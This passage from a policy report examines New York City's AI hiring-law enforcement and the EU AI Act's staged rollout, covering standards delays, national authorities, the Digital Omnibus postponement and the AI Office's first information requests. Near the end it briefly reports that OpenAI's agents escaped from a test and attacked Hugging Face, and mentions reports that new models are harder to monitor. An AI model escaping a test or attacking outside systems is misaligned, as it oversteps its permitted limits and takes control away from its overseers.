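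It was clear from the start that DCWP lacked technical staff. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources to fill the gap. The law was therefore an unfunded mandate. Mayuga called the agency's approach "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

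The review of 32 companies is the best evidence on the third cause, a shortage of experts, because the other two causes had little effect on the review. These companies had already published audits, and DCWP did not need a complaint to find them. It still missed most of the problems that the state auditors identified. A shortage of experts can't fully explain this failure, because DCWP didn't ask the city's technology office to help with the review, even though that office had helped with the rules.

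More money and a determined commissioner could improve the reviews and reduce the dependence on complaints without a change in the law. DCWP also partly controls the definition, because it wrote the three cases that determine when an employer needs an audit. It could propose a broader rule without another council vote, although the rule would still have to fit the words "substantially assist or replace". A minimum impact ratio or a duty on vendors would probably need new legislation.

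## The rollout of the EU AI Act

New York City assigned its hiring law to one existing agency, but the European Union's AI Act depends on the European Commission, 27 national governments, two standards organisations and a set of testing bodies. Some of the Act's rules require work from all of them before companies can easily comply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The bans on certain uses of AI and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began on schedule. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days before they were due to start.

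### Two routes to the companies

The Act regulates models separately from systems. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can do many kinds of work. A system is the product or service that people use. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this arrangement a hybrid. The rules on systems depend on risk. The Act bans some uses outright, imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest alone.

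A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may serve a sensitive purpose on the Act's list, which according to National Law Review includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Or it may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. For the maker of such a device, the delegation chain has seven steps:

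1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass the Act.
2. The Commission writes guidance and asks two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards.
3. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards, which take legal effect once the EU's Official Journal lists them.
4. Each member state names a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority.
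5. The notifying authority approves testing bodies, which then become "notified bodies".
6. The manufacturer designs the device to meet the requirements, and a notified body assesses it before sale where the law requires that.
7. The market surveillance authority checks devices already on sale, and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines.

Most systems on the list of sensitive purposes do not go through the fifth step or the outside assessment. Only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor, so a company that sells recruitment software will judge its own compliance. The rules for general-purpose models involve only the legislators, the Commission and the developer.

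The Act also created a board of national representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum, none of which has enforcement powers. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* lists 88 responsibilities at the national level, 18 of them for setting up the governance system.

### What harmonised standards do

A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into something an engineer can test. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to detect and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how much data is enough. New York City's agency answered such questions with a formula for the impact ratio, but the EU left them to the standards organisations.

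The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) also explains that the law presumes a system to be compliant if it conforms to a harmonised standard. A company can comply without one, but it must then show that its own method is good enough. If a company tests its recruitment software only for differences between men and women, one country's authority might accept that, while another's might want tests by age and ethnic origin as well. The company might then have to test the same software twice or redesign it after it is on sale. Without a standard, each notified body must also decide for itself what counts as a good result.

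The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so they began work while the requirements could still change. They missed their first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, which left too little time, and they missed that deadline too. One standard came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

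The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. Responsible Care's later audits checked much the same thing and had no discernible effect on emissions. Good procedures may well lead to better systems, but a developer trying to measure bias or accuracy will get more help from the standards still missing.

### Deadlines met and missed

| Task | Original deadline | Result |
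|---|---|---|
| States list the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 | All 27 had done so by June 2026 |
| Bans on certain uses begin | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| CEN and CENELEC deliver standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
| States name both kinds of authority | 2 August 2025 | Nine had done so by June 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | On time |
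| AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| High-risk duties begin for the listed purposes | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties begin for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Most of the items marked "on time" are dates set in law, which pass whether or not anyone has prepared for them. The delays occurred where an organisation had to produce something first.

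### Nine states out of 27

Most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline to designate national authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of those designations. Ireland, by contrast, had named some 15 authorities by September 2025 and described itself as one of the few states fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025).

The European Commission publishes a list of contact points for the AI Act, one for each member state. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the role as the link between a country's authorities, the AI Office and the other member states. In March 2026, the list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states. In a version from around that time, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, three of the eight were still awaiting final adoption in their own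 countries.

The list is an imperfect measure of what states have done. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although the Future of Life Institute counts all four among the states that have named both kinds of authority. It included Latvia, where the institute found only a government report recommending who should do the work.

By the institute's own count, last updated on 17 June 2026, nine states had named both authorities, 12 had named one or published a plan, and six had named neither. At least three of the nine missed the deadline, because the laws in Italy, Slovenia and Finland took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. At most six of the 27 states, or 22 percent, therefore met it in full.

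Even the count of nine is disputable. The institute lists Denmark as complete under a law in force since August 2025. But a year later, B.T.'s newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) said that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. The institute and the newspaper may be referring to different duties, since new transparency rules had taken effect the week of the report.

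A later survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), suggests more progress, with 72 regulators catalogued in 30 European countries by September. But it lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries with a central AI authority, and none of the three had formally appointed one as of June. Unless all three did so over the summer, the survey includes bodies that governments were expected to appoint but had not yet appointed.

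Most of the 12 states with partial arrangements were waiting for legislation. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June both chambers of parliament still had to vote on it. Luxembourg's government had introduced its bill in December 2024. Poland's lower house passed one on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house. Spain had founded a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but its notifying authority was still only proposed in a draft law. In many countries, this one step in the EU's rollout thus requires the agreement of a ministry, a cabinet and two chambers of parliament.

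The same 27 governments all listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which mostly meant identifying existing institutions such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Naming a market surveillance authority often required a new law and a decision about which ministry or regulator would gain power. The difference suggests that the number and difficulty of approvals mattered, as they did for California's coastal commissions. Governments also had more time to catch up on listing the rights bodies, because that deadline came earlier.

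### Why the states were late together

At least 21 of the 27 member states were late in naming their authorities. If each state had had an independent 95 percent chance of naming them on time, the probability of all 27 doing so would have been 0.95²⁷, or about one in four, by Pressman and Wildavsky's formula. On average, between one and two states would have been late, and six or more would have been late only about once in 500 attempts.

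A lower probability for each state would correct the average, but it would still treat the delays as independent, when the states had common reasons to be late. They were all preparing to enforce rules whose standards didn't exist yet, and they all needed people who understood AI, few of whom work in government. Each could also see that others were late. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, but a government might reasonably doubt that it would pursue 20 members at once. States had even less reason to hurry after November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

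An example with invented figures shows how much such common causes matter. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that conditions are good, in which case each state has a 95 percent chance of being on time, and a 70 percent chance that they are bad, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Each state's overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 35.5 percent. If the states were independent, the chance that all 27 would be on time would be 0.355²⁷, or less than one in a trillion. With shared conditions, it is about 0.3 × 0.95²⁷, or one in 13. Any strong common cause makes both complete success and widespread failure more likely than they would be if the states were independent. The Commission could therefore help many states at once by removing the cause, for instance by getting the standards finished.

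A delay in one member state does little to slow the others. Ireland can inspect systems on its own market while Austria is still choosing a regulator, and a manufacturer can use a notified body in another member state. A missing authority mainly harms people in that country, who have no obvious place at home to take a complaint. But every state and company relies on the same set of standards, so a delay by CEN and CENELEC affects the whole EU.

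### Staff

A government can name an authority through a legal act, but the authority needs people and money before it can do its work. The Act requires governments to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act*). It does not define "adequate", and the EU does not pay for the staff.

Headcounts would be hard to compare, because most states have given the work to regulators with other jobs. By Cabas Arráiz's count, two-thirds of countries divide it among several bodies. Ireland's 15 market surveillance authorities existed before the Act, and the government planned a National AI Office to coordinate them by August 2026. Finland's authorities include its energy and medicines regulators. These regulators know their industries, and a medicines regulator can probably judge a diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency could. But each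 may need its own AI specialists, and 15 bodies will find it harder to hire them than one would. Germany plans to give both main roles to its network regulator, and Spain has its dedicated agency. Concentrating the work makes hiring simpler but leaves more of the industry knowledge in other bodies.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people worked in the AI Office unit responsible for evaluating advanced models in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late September the *New York Times* put the office's AI safety unit at about 40. The two figures probably describe the same unit. It has somewhat more staff than the American testing centre could afford on $10 million a year, but it must also enforce a law, and the *Times* reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

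### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would postpone duties due to apply under the Act in August 2026. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. For about eight months, companies had to either prepare for duties that might be delayed or count on a postponement that was not yet law.

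The main change gave providers of systems for the listed purposes another 16 months and makers of regulated products another 12. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the dates were moved because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities. It argues that applying the duties anyway would have raised costs so much that keeping the original date no longer made sense. Companies and other stakeholders had told the Commission that they needed clearer instructions and that some duties were a heavy burden for smaller firms.

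This account is more candid than most explanations for a delay, since the Commission, the member states and the standards bodies were themselves responsible for the missing pieces. It is also largely convincing, because a manufacturer that invested in its own compliance method in early 2026 might have had to replace it once a standard appeared.

The Omnibus also made changes that the late standards don't explain. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also moved machinery mostly out of the Act and into its own product law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to include comparable AI requirements. Finally, it narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency does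 not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people or property.

The delay was partly due to a change of political will. The *New York Times* found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and supporters of the Omnibus said they wanted to cut burdens on business. But weak implementation seems to have come first, since CEN and CENELEC missed both of their deadlines, and most member states missed theirs, before the Commission proposed any postponement. Those failures gave politicians who already wanted lighter rules a practical reason for delay that was hard to dispute.

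### Who gains from the delay

Critics can object that the delay rewards those who prepared late. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from it, while a competitor that did nothing saved the expense. The delay also favored late governments, since some states passed their laws more or less on time but the date moved for everyone, partly because others were late. If companies and governments conclude that the EU will move a deadline when enough of them miss it, they will take the next one less seriously.

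The rules for older systems strengthen the objection. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk duties, while a company that launches a similar product in January 2028 must meet them all. By delaying the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, the EU gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt products.

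Frequently updated software may not keep the exemption for long, since a significant design change triggers the full duties. Much will depend on what national authorities count as significant. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid large changes, including some that would make their systems safer.

Enforcing the original date would also have been unfair, because companies would have borne the consequences of delays they did not cause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing its requirements leaves them just as excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time.

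The value of the extra time depends on how the Commission and the standards bodies use it. The legislators told the Commission to have the supporting material ready "in due time", and some of it is in preparation. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. It invited comments until January, which leaves most of a year to finish the template.

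Other deadlines leave less time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, three months before the duties for the listed purposes begin. Under certain conditions, notified bodies approved under existing product laws may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 2026. They will need approval under the Act itself by the time this permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. To speed up approval, the Omnibus lets a testing body apply once under both the Act and an existing product law, where that law provides for a single application.

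### The rules that began on time

The bans, which cover practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied to companies since February 2025, but enforcement depends largely on national authorities, which many states lacked. Some work was under way by 18 November 2026, when member states compared their experience of policing prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

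The duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. Following a harmonised standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, but following the code does not. The Commission could, however, use the code without waiting for the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which probably did much to keep the rules on models on schedule.

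According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's eighth commitment requires a developer to decide who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work of managing them, and who provides assurance that this work is being done. The developer must describe this division of responsibility in its safety framework. It must also give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

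"Appropriate" is vague, however, and a company could argue that a small share of its computing power was enough. The report, which appeared more than a year after the duties began, offers a legal interpretation and a checklist. It focuses on the allocation of responsibilities because that measure most needed clarification, and it covers the measure on resources in less depth.

The contrast between models and high-risk systems is fairly good evidence that the length of the implementation chain matters. The same legislators wrote both sets of rules, and the political climate changed for both. The Commission could supervise a few dozen model developers itself, while the high-risk rules depended on 27 governments and a full set of standards. Politics may also have played a part, because many leading model developers are American, while the high-risk duties fall on many European manufacturers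 and employers.

### First use of the enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

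The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests covered the risks of the most advanced models, while others covered copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data.

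The EU's regulator took three weeks to start, which is quick for a new regulator, and it used its powers more broadly than New York City's agency ever did. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had made the subject urgent. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, whereas California decided that its own reporting rules did not cover it. The EU's position is still uncertain, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the agents had escaped from a test.

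On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. Regnier called the Act "fully enforced", but this was an exaggeration because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties six weeks earlier.

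In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Such requests can lead to an evaluation or a fine, but neither appears to have followed by early December. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The Commission's enforcement powers were then only about two months old, and a case against a large company would normally take much longer.

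The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, it must say within four months whether it will. The legislators wrote that the Commission "should" give the office enough permanent expert staff, but left the funding to the EU's ordinary budget. If that budget doesn't grow, the new tasks will be an unfunded mandate.

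In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers identified another weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. The most demanding duties on developers depend on what the developers themselves report, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. The signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models itself, so it mainly needs more specialists and computing power.
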